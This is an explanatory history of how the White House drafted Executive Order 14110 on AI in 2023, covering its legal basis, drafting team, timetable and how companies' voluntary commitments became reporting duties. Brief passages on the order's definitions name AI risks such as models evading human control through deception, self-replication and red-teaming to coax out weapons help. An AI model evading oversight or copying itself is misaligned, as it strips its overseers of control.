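# How the Biden White House drafted Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence

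## What the order was and what its drafters started from

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. A group working from the White House chief of staff's office wrote it over about seven months. The order gave federal departments dozens of tasks, with deadlines from 30 to 540 days after signing, and required the Department of Commerce to collect safety information from companies building the largest AI models. The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is on pages 75191 to 75226 of volume 88 of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, in the issue of 1 November 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

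### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a signed directive from the President, usually to the officials who run federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, though hardly anyone now disputes that the power exists. Their legal force comes only from the powers that Article II of the Constitution gives the President and those that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress.

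An executive order has no legal effect unless a statute or the Constitution authorises it. The standard case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. Later courts took their test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, the President's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

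The drafters therefore needed a statute behind any duty they placed on a private company, and could not invent a licence or a fine. They relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and directed most of the order at the government itself. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

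The president also cannot direct spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law in which Congress releases funds for a stated purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) explains. The drafters acknowledged this in section 13(b), which makes the whole order subject to available appropriations. Elsewhere, they directed money that Congress had already provided. For example, they told the Small Business Administration to give priority to AI when awarding up to $2 million in bonus prizes from an existing competition.

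The drafters also had to choose their verbs carefully. They left independent regulators, which Congress designed to work at some distance from the President, out of the order's definition of "agency". So the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, "is encouraged to consider" using its powers. Summaries tend to lose this distinction. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, write that the section instructs the commission to use its rulemaking authority, which is stronger than the order's wording. Commands to cabinet departments also varied in strength. The Secretary of State had to streamline visa processing for AI experts, but only had to "consider" starting a rulemaking on exchange visitors.

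Finally, a later President can cancel an order with a signature. Trump did so in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Order 14110. He confirmed the revocation in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He added that the national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. President Barack Obama had declared that emergency in 2015, and part of Biden's order relied on it.

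### The formal route to signature

President John F. Kennedy set the procedure for preparing executive orders in *Executive Order 11030* (1962), which later presidents have amended but not replaced. The originating agency sends its draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, with a letter explaining the draft's purpose, effect and relation to existing law. If the OMB director approves, the draft goes to the Attorney General for review of "both form and legality", which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does in practice. The Office of the Federal Register then checks for clerical errors and passes the draft to the President. In urgent cases, the Attorney General may send it to the President directly.

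A draft can still go to the President if the budget director or the Attorney General disapproves of it, but a statement of the reasons must go with it.

Most of the work happens between these steps. Richards, relying on a legal scholar's interviews with former officials, says that OMB sends a draft to the interested agencies, which comment on policy and law and argue over exact wording, commonly through at least three drafts. After the legal review, the White House staff secretary makes sure the President's own offices agree, then sends the draft to the President with a memo on any remaining disputes. Presidents rarely take part before that point. Some orders begin with an agency that wants a policy it cannot impose on other agencies, while others, including Order 14110, begin in the White House.

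None of this binds a President. Kennedy's order contains no penalty for skipping a step, and court challenges to executive orders are usually about their substance, not how they were drafted. Richards cites a *New York Times* report that Trump signed the first travel ban, in 2017, with little or no legal review. The formal route is therefore a good guide to which offices would normally have seen a draft of Order 14110, but it doesn't show what any of them changed.

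### The thirteen sections

The finished order has this shape:

1. **Purpose**
2. **Policy and Principles**: eight principles for agencies to follow
3. **Definitions**: 33 terms
4. **Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology**: testing standards, company reports, foreign cloud customers, weapons risks, labels for AI-made content
5. **Promoting Innovation and Competition**: visas, research, patents and copyright, small firms
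6. **Supporting Workers**: studies of job losses, guidance for employers
7. **Advancing Equity and Civil Rights**: criminal justice, public benefits, hiring, housing
8. **Protecting Consumers, Patients, Passengers, and Students**: health care, transport, schools, telecommunications
9. **Protecting Privacy**: data that agencies buy, privacy technology
10. **Advancing Federal Government Use of AI**: a chief AI officer in each agency, minimum safeguards, recruitment
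11. **Strengthening American Leadership Abroad**: allies, technical standards
12. **Implementation**: a White House AI Council
13. **General Provisions**: the limits of law and money

Section 4 is the longest, and a reader needs a few technical ideas to follow it.

### The technical terms

A modern AI model is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, train it further and strip out its safeguards. The drafters raised this danger in section 4.6, which covers models whose weights anyone can download.

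A foundation model is a model trained on such broad data that people can adapt it to many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. They learn mostly by self-supervision, in which the training program hides a piece of the data, such as the next word in a sentence, and scores the model's prediction of it, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

The drafters wrote rules for a narrower class, the "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly useful model, generally self-supervised, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful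 cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards for end users.

Developers measure the size of a training run by counting operations, the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out. Most are floating-point operations, which work on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation, but the drafters counted whole-number (integer) operations too. The order's main threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. This is a total, whereas engineers give computing speed in operations per second. The order also covers computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. If such a cluster could run at top speed throughout, it would reach the 10^26 total in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

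In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or do harm so that its developer learns of its flaws. They might, for instance, try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen. The order's definition, in section 3(d), covers discriminatory outputs as well as misuse and unforeseen behaviour, so the term could serve both officials worried about civil rights and those worried about weapons.

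### The texts the drafters inherited

In section 2(d), the drafters named three earlier documents the administration would build on: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, and Executive Order 14091, Biden's order on racial equity.

The Blueprint came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the President's science office. The office had announced the project in October 2021, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, and the National Law Review dates the release to 4 October 2022. Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, lists its five principles:

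- automated systems should be safe and should work
- algorithms should not discriminate
- people's data should stay private
- people should get notice of an automated system and an explanation of it
- people should be able to turn to a human being instead

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes itself in a legal disclaimer as a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The disclaimer adds that the principles do not limit lawful police, intelligence or national security work.

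The Blueprint's influence is clearest in section 10.1(b)(iv), where the drafters told OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and to derive some of them from the Blueprint and the risk framework. The list includes public consultation, checks on data quality, steps against discrimination, notice that an agency is using AI, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. The section began to turn the 2022 advice into obligations for agencies, although the drafters softened it with "where appropriate" and excluded national security systems, much as the Blueprint had. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the order took much of the Blueprint's vision, narrowed its scope and made it "more concrete".

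The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework gave the drafters a common reference for technical work. They told the Department of Homeland Security to build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and they made its principles a guide for American work on international standards. They also ordered NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. That instruction suggests they thought the original inadequate for systems such as ChatGPT, which had appeared two months before the framework.

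Order 14091, which Biden signed on 16 February 2023, concerned racial equity and support for underserved communities across the federal government. Unlike the Blueprint, it was already a presidential directive. In the civil rights sections of Order 14110, the drafters told the Attorney General and the agencies to act consistently with Order 14091 when they dealt with discrimination involving AI. They also gave each agency's new chief AI officer responsibilities from section 4(b) of Order 14091, along with duties from Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, which Trump had issued in December 2020. Trump revoked Orders 14091 and 14110 together in January 2025.

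The drafters cited the three documents in the principle on equity and civil rights, but they cited no earlier policy in section 2(a), the principle on safety and security. Dougall and Ostrowski add another forerunner, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House. Those commitments are a more likely source for the rules on the largest models than a white paper on civil rights.

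### The evidence on the drafting

The published text is the firmest evidence. It shows what Biden ordered, who had to do it and by when. But it doesn't record which options were rejected or who proposed each clause. Where it resembles an earlier document, the drafters may have borrowed from that document, or two groups of officials may have had the same idea.

In on-the-record interviews, people whose position is known give their reasons, but they do so after the fact and with a policy to defend. Buchanan spoke to CSIS, a Washington research institute, in December 2024, 42 days before leaving office, when the incoming President's party had pledged to repeal the order. He called the administration's approach a light touch and broadly non-regulatory. That description fits much of the text but is hard to reconcile with section 4.2, where Biden directed Commerce to require reports from companies.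 When the interviewer passed on a panellist's remark that the order and a later national security memorandum on AI read like the work of two different administrations, Buchanan replied that the same people had written them. He is a good source on who wrote the documents, but he had a stake in whether they were seen as consistent.

Reports from anonymous sources can reveal disputes that officials will not discuss on the record. Readers cannot judge what such a source saw or wanted, so these accounts deserve more weight when a document or a second, independent source supports them. Documents obtained since the signing are better evidence of who sent what to whom, and when. But they are incomplete, because they include only what someone kept and then agreed or was required to release. A document showing that a proposal reached the White House also does not prove that the drafters used it.

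## The team, its meetings and its timetable

Jeff Zients became White House chief of staff in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. From that spring, his office ran the administration's AI policy work under his deputy, Bruce Reed. On Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, a podcast episode recorded after he left government, Reed called the drafting "quite a scramble" and credited "a couple of great people" without naming them. The most likely candidates are Ben Buchanan, who became special adviser on AI in June 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy aide whom Reed had earlier called a driving force behind the order.

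### Why the chief of staff's office

Two other parts of the White House were plausible candidates to lead the drafting. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Biden turned to its director, Arati Prabhakar, when he had questions about AI, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). The National Security Council, the staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, had spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Any explanation of why neither was chosen is partly guesswork, but each had an obvious weakness.

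The science office had expertise but little leverage. Dean Ball, who worked there under Trump, told the interview newsletter Statecraft that on technology the office is traditionally the "little brother" of the National Security Council, which usually has far more staff and hard power. He was describing the office in general, not its role in 2023.

The National Security Council could get departments to move, but only slowly. Buchanan, who worked on the chip limits, recalled in ChinaTalk's late 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group of aides arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was decisive, but took until 2022 to get the government to act. He thought some of that delay was appropriate, given the size of the companies and the country affected. The council's security staff also had no natural authority over hiring software or medical algorithms, and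 the officials working on AI in 2023 wanted to address jobs and discrimination as well as cyberattacks.

A chief of staff manages the President's time and speaks to the Cabinet on the President's behalf, so Zients could draw on both staffs and press any department for an answer. He also knew the technology business. Diamond's CNN report of 20 June 2023, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, quoted a senior official who called Zients an "accelerator" of the work. Zients told Diamond that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he and Reed both worked to persuade companies to make public pledges.

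### The drafters and their superiors

Reed was a political adviser, not a technologist. He described his career to congressional staff in the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025). He earned two degrees in English, came to Washington in 1985 to write speeches for Senator Al Gore, and worked on domestic policy through all eight years of the Clinton administration. In 2011 he became Vice President Biden's chief of staff. During the 2020 campaign he travelled as Biden's policy adviser, sitting next to him in a van for 400 or 500 miles a day. He probably knew as well as almost anyone in the White House what Biden would sign.

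Reed had also helped to regulate technology companies before. During Trump's first term he moved to California and, by his own account, helped write the state's 2018 privacy law, which lets residents find out what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. It was the first broad state law on how ordinary businesses handle consumers' data. Reed told Sidecar that it was the first privacy law of any kind in the United States, but Congress had passed a Privacy Act for federal records in 1974. He also said that California's law had become, in effect, the national standard.

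Congress failed to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that cleared a House committee in July 2022 but never got a vote in the full House. A year later, senior officials told Diamond that some problems with AI would need legislation, but that they could and must start with executive action. The bill's failure is a plausible reason for that view, though the officials Diamond quoted did not mention it.

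They did mention social media, which they thought Washington had failed to regulate early enough. Reed shared that concern, and traced his interest to being a parent when the first iPhones came out. He told Sidecar that no company wants to be "the next Facebook" and answer for a long crisis in young people's mental health. He had worked with Common Sense Media, a non-profit group concerned with children and technology, and returned to it after leaving office, according to the group's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). Its founder, Jim Steyer, was one of eight outside experts who met Biden in San Francisco in June 2023.

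Buchanan worked on cybersecurity and AI as a professor at Georgetown University before he joined the White House in 2021. After the chip limits, he moved to a post with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy staff, where, he told ChinaTalk, he "had more control". He said that the President, Reed and national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave him and his colleagues political protection throughout.

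Kelly, a lawyer, worked on financial regulation and technology at the National Economic Council, the President's economic policy staff, under its director, Lael Brainard. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits her with driving the order's domestic parts, which covered competition, privacy, workers and consumers. She also helped lead talks with allies. An administration official told TIME that she had taken part from the beginning, and Buchanan, speaking to the Washington AI Network (2024), called her "a key partner in the executive order". All this praise came from colleagues, much of it when she was appointed to run the government's new AI Safety Institute, but it is consistent and specific about which parts were hers.

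Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist, sat in Biden's Cabinet. She had become director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1993, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How does this country do big things?* (2023), so she had already led the agency that would receive much of the order's technical work. In 2023 she explained AI to the President and often spoke publicly for the effort.

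Sullivan's staff worked on cybersecurity risks from AI and on a common position with the G7 group of large democracies. Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department, which includes both the standards institute and the bureau that would collect reports from AI companies. Commerce and the Department of Homeland Security led work on the national security recommendations, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting with four AI chief executives on 4 May and later represented the United States at the British AI safety summit.

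The White House (2023) readout of the 4 May meeting is the best document on which senior officials took part. It lists Harris, Raimondo, Prabhakar, Zients, Reed, Sullivan and Brainard, along with the domestic policy adviser, Susan Rice, the White House counsel, Stuart Delery, and a senior adviser, Mike Donilon. Buchanan and Kelly are not on the list, but attendance is a much better guide to rank than to who wrote the text.

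### Meetings and an inventory of rules

Senior officials met on AI two or three times a week from the spring. Diamond, MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* and Boak (2023), in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, all reported this. They are not three independent confirmations, because the reports appeared around the time of the same presidential trip and MeriTalk quotes the figure from a White House announcement. The announcement used the word "principals", which in White House usage means the heads of offices, not their staff. Diamond also reported that AI came up regularly at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers.

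A senior official told Diamond that, early on, the administration was listing existing regulations that could apply to AI and working out where new ones were needed. For example, the Fair Housing Act already forbids racial discrimination in renting, so the housing department doesn't need a new law to cover landlords who choose tenants with an algorithm. It can explain how the existing one applies. If no statute covers a problem, the administration has to seek a voluntary promise or ask Congress to act.

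The official gave neither the length of the list nor its contents, and the link to the finished text is an inference, though a reasonable one. In section 7.3, for example, the drafters told the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening under the Fair Housing Act. Buchanan later summed up the administration's position in the same spirit, saying discrimination that was illegal before AI is still illegal when an algorithm does it.

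The officials thought they were working in an unusual way. In CyberScoop's *White House is fast-tracking executive order on artificial intelligence*, Prabhakar said in August that it was "not just the normal process accelerated" but "a completely different process". She praised the departments for "stepping up". Reed's explanation was that AI was new to everyone, so people had not yet decided what turf to protect. That may be true of the early meetings, but it fits less well with Buchanan's memories of the chip limits, which took officials more than a year even though that problem was also new.

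### From several orders to one

The main dates in 2023 run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Zients becomes chief of staff; Biden signs Order 14091 on racial equity |
| March or April | Biden sees a demonstration of ChatGPT in the Oval Office |
| Spring | Senior officials start to meet on AI two or three times a week |
| 4 May | Harris and senior officials meet four AI chief executives |
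| June | Buchanan becomes special adviser; Biden and Barack Obama discuss AI |
| 20 June | Biden meets eight experts in San Francisco; officials promise executive orders for the summer |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments |
| 9 August | Biden signs a separate order on American investment in Chinese technology |
| Mid-August | Prabhakar discusses work on a single AI order |
| 12 September | Eight more companies make commitments |
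| 14 September | House members question officials; executive action is still in preparation |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides go through the order in the Oval Office |
| 30 October | Biden signs; the G7 publishes its code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1 November | The British summit opens at Bletchley Park |

The timetable's starting date is slightly uncertain. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, writes that Prabhakar carried a laptop into the Oval Office in March. Diamond dates a ChatGPT demonstration to early April, and Landers and Barr also say April. Either Levy's date is off by a few weeks or Biden had more than one lesson. Counting from early April, Biden signed the order a little under seven months later.

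In June the officials expected to move much faster. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023) is a digest of press coverage in which one official promised "decisive actions" over the coming weeks and another hinted that something might come that week. Diamond reported that the summer's measures would include more than one executive order, and that the President's budget office would issue guidance on how agencies use and buy AI.

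The companies' commitments arrived on time, but the other planned actions were late or took a different form. *Summer of AI Action*, a list by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an executive order on 9 August that restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Officials may have been counting it when they spoke of several orders. By mid-August CyberScoop was reporting work on "an executive order", and in mid-September The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration was still preparing its actions. The budget office published its draft guidance on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order.

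The reason for the delay is unclear. Merging several texts may have caused some of it, because one order covering most of the government cannot go out until the slowest department finishes its part. The drafters also built on the companies' commitments, and the second group of companies did not sign until September. A White House official told Landers and Barr that Biden wanted his advisers to take the time they needed, which seems to conflict with his better-known instruction to hurry.

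International events probably determined when the process ended. Officials knew by June that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety in the autumn. Boak and O'Brien noted in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (2023) that Harris was to attend it in the week Biden signed. Without the order, she would have had company promises but little new law to show. Emerson Collective's *Unpacking Biden's AI plan* (2023), the notes to a podcast episode, calls the release "timed strategically", but this is the producers' interpretation, not an official statement. The G7 had begun talks on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May, and its leaders published their code of conduct on the day of the signing. Sullivan's staff had been coordinating with the G7 since at least June, so the shared date is unlikely to be pure coincidence. Neither event explains why the order was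 not issued during the summer.

### Barack Obama's advice

Obama advised the team from outside. An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that the former President met leaders of AI companies and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He also spoke to academics, advocacy groups and leaders in Congress, including Senator Chuck Schumer. NBC News gave a similar account. According to The Daily Beast's retelling, *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, Obama held video meetings with West Wing staff at Biden's request and helped prepare companies to accept testing before release. Aides said Biden had never before asked for Obama's help on a major policy. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet retelling the same NBC story, names Zients, Reed and Sullivan as Obama's contacts.

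The accounts differ in small ways. A White House official told Landers and Barr that the two men discussed AI over lunch in June, while NBC reported that they spoke by phone that month and had lunch later. More important, almost all the information comes from aides to one man or the other, who had reason to present the partnership warmly. Zients said on the record that Obama's advice was "critical". But nobody in these accounts attributes a particular clause to Obama, and the meetings and introductions they describe are not enough to support the headline claim that he "helped draft" the policy.

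### What a small central team gained and cost

The clearest gain was speed. The 2023 team covered most of the government in about seven months, while the chip limits, which concerned one industry and a few agencies, had taken two years, a fair pace for that work. The team also put security and domestic policy into one text. Buchanan knew the case for monitoring the largest models, Kelly knew consumer and labour policy, and both had superiors who could take a dispute to the President. If the National Security Council and the science office had written separate orders, each might have left out the other's concerns.

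Agencies that had not run the drafting process had to carry out the order. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the chip limits was a similar worry, that the government might be unable to enforce them because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was chronically short of money. The drafters gave that bureau the job of collecting safety information from AI companies. Buchanan rejected the argument, and says the government hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up its capacity. He also said in June 2024 that agencies had met every deadline so far. That answers part of Ho's concern, although meeting a deadline doesn't show that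 an agency did the work well.

Drafting the order centrally also kept its text out of public view. A President does not have to publish a draft order for comment, as agencies usually must with a new regulation, so outsiders could dispute the team's ideas but not its wording. Republicans had little part in the drafting. Representative Nancy Mace, who doubted in September that Biden's team understood AI, opened a House Oversight Committee hearing the following March by complaining that the order was "monumentally lengthy" and involved dozens of agencies.

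The drafters tried to keep control of those agencies after the signing. In section 12 they made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, chair of a new White House AI Council. Reed convened the council in January 2024 to review the first three months of work, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The arrangement gave the departments a senior official to answer to for as long as Biden remained in office.

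## From the companies' July commitments to the October text

The team's first large result came in July 2023, when seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined them in September. The White House published the commitments while it was still drafting the order, so readers can compare the two texts and see which commitments the drafters made compulsory, which they passed to agencies and which they left out.

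### How officials and companies wrote the commitments

The talks began on 4 May 2023, when Harris and senior officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as Diamond reported. According to the White House readout, the group discussed the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public, for people to be able to check that a system is safe, and for developers to protect their systems from attackers. The July commitments addressed all three needs with promises to publish reports, test models and guard model weights.

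The readout records only that the chief executives would keep engaging with the administration. According to Politico's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, published the week of the signing, officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they might agree to. Buchanan described much the same sequence to the Washington AI Network.

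Neither account attributes a particular line to a company or an official, and descriptions from the time differ on who was in charge. In June, a senior official told Diamond that the companies' commitments were being "crafted in coordination with the White House". In July, the White House announced that it had "secured" the commitments, while AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) called them safeguards "brokered" by the administration.

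Reed had bargained in a similar way over California's 2018 privacy law. A state senator asked him to help with a bill that would satisfy the backer of a ballot initiative without provoking the technology companies into killing it. The hardest question was when people could sue over misuse of their data, and Reed worked out that Apple might be willing to negotiate. The bill passed, though privacy advocates thought it far too weak and the industry thought it unworkable. If Reed took a similar approach in 2023, that would explain why his office started with what the companies could accept.

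The commitments took eleven weeks rather than the expected month. In the meantime, the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. It also consulted 20 governments, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and Chile, according to the official fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their commitments at the White House. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists seven company leaders at that meeting, of whom only Amodei had been among the chief executives at the May meeting. According to the fact sheet, the administration was also "currently developing an executive order".

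Raimondo and Zients announced the second group on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Officials changed an important clause for these companies. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), limited them to models more powerful overall than the signing company's own most advanced model.

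The change made sense for the newcomers because, under the July wording, a smaller developer could have released one model after another without having to test any of them, as long as none surpassed GPT-4. But neither version covered models the companies were already selling.

### What became of each promise

The table compares the eight July commitments with the order as printed in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the table, "legal duty" means a duty that the order told the Commerce Department to impose within 90 days under the Defense Production Act.

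| July commitment | Closest part of the order | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with outside experts | 4.1(a)(ii), 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Legal duty to report test results; guidance on how to test |
| Share safety information with governments and other companies | 4.2(a)(i) | Legal duty to report to the government; no duty to share with other companies |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 4.2(a)(i)(B) | Legal duty to report who holds the weights and how the company protects them |
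| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None | Dropped |
| Label AI-made images, video and sound | 4.5, 10.1(b)(viii)(C) | Handed to agencies for a report and guidance |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and risks | 8(a) | Dropped as a duty; encouragement to independent regulators to clarify what they expect |
| Research bias, privacy and other risks to society | 5.2(a), 9(c) | Handed to agencies, mainly as funding for research |
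| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 5.2(e)–(h) | Handed to agencies |

All the legal duties require reporting to the government. In July, for example, the companies promised to protect model weights by limiting access to people whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats and keeping the weights in a secure environment. Section 4.2 required a company to describe its protections but set no minimum, so on the wording alone, a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

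The order also addressed models that developers chose to give away. The July text had mostly left these alone, since the companies' promise covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights. In section 4.6, the drafters told Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of such models and report to the President within 270 days, but they left the decision on restrictions for later.

The drafters made only part of the companies' promise on information sharing compulsory. The companies had said they would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for common standards. Section 4.2 required companies to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. It did not require them to warn competitors about a newly discovered danger or to report each attempt at misuse.

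Of the companies' July commitments, the one on labelling changed the most from a company promise into a task for officials, even though Biden was personally worried about fake images and voices. The companies had promised watermarks or records of origin for realistic AI-made sound and pictures. Section 4.5 of the order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on the available techniques and another 180 to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own official content. If every office had used all its time, this last step would have come in June 2025, 600 days after the signing. None of these steps required companies to label anything. The order's definition of watermarking did cover text, however, which the companies' promise had not.

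The order did not turn the companies' July promise of public reports into a requirement. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government had no legal authority to make companies give such information to the public, and that what it could compel was "ultimately a congressional question". Section 4.2 therefore required companies to report to the government, while publication remained voluntary. This was a loss for outside researchers. Buchanan said that the idea of transparency reports had come from civil society.

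### Red-teaming from July to October

The testing promise changed most between the two texts, and it also shows the borrowing most clearly. In July the companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, national security and risks to society. They promised a detailed testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release covered by the commitments, and said they would publish their testing procedures. The July text did not define red-teaming.

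Once companies had to report red-teaming results, the government needed to define red-teaming. The drafters did so in section 3(d), but the definition does not say how much testing is enough. In section 4.1(a)(ii), they told NIST to write guidelines for such tests within 270 days, by late July 2024. In section 4.2(a), they told Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days, by late January, about six months before the guidelines were due.

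That left a gap of about six months in which companies would have to report results but would have no official guidance on testing. The drafters filled it with a temporary list of subjects, which closely resembles the list the companies had accepted in July:

| July list of risks to test for | Temporary list in the order |
|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors |
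| Help with finding and exploiting software flaws | Discovery of software flaws and development of ways to exploit them |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Ability of a model to copy itself | Self-replication or propagation |
| Bias and discrimination | None |

The first four subjects are the same and in the same order. The match on self-replication is especially significant because it was not a standard subject of federal regulation in 2023. The drafters most likely worked from the July list, although both lists could derive from an earlier one.

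The drafters may have left bias out of the reporting duty because the duty rested on a national defence statute, which would have been an awkward basis for asking about discrimination. They dealt with discrimination elsewhere in the order and kept "discriminatory outputs" in the definition of red-teaming, so NIST could still have brought the subject back through its guidance.

Suppose a company finished training a model in the spring of 2024. The model was more powerful than anything on the market, and training had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the order's threshold. If the company had signed the July commitments, it had promised to test for all five kinds of risk, consult outside experts and publish a report when it released the model. The order required it to tell the government about its training work, its security and the results of "any" red-teaming it had conducted on the four subjects,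 so if it had not tested for self-replication, it had no result to report. If training had used half the threshold amount of computing, section 4.2 would have required no report on the model, but the July promise would still have applied.

The duty was therefore narrower than the promise in several ways, but a company could not withdraw from it at will, and the results went to officials who could ask further questions. It also applied to companies that had never signed the White House commitments, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which joined a similar set at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

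Buchanan described the rule as stronger than its wording. He said the order held companies accountable "to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests", and compelled them to hand over detailed results before releasing their systems. But section 4.2 calls for information "on an ongoing basis" and doesn't mention release. Before NIST's guidance, it covers only tests a company has already chosen to run. Buchanan may have been describing how Commerce meant to use its power. He explained that officials would base later questions on the guidance due in July 2024 and expected companies to change their procedures in response. That would have pressured companies to test without ordering them to.

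### A first draft, or the companies' own terms?

From the start, officials presented the commitments as a step towards binding rules. The July text describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". After the signing, Buchanan said of the commitments that "we built on that with the executive order", and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) used almost the same words. Buchanan also told CSIS that the G7 code of conduct relied heavily on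 the commitments.

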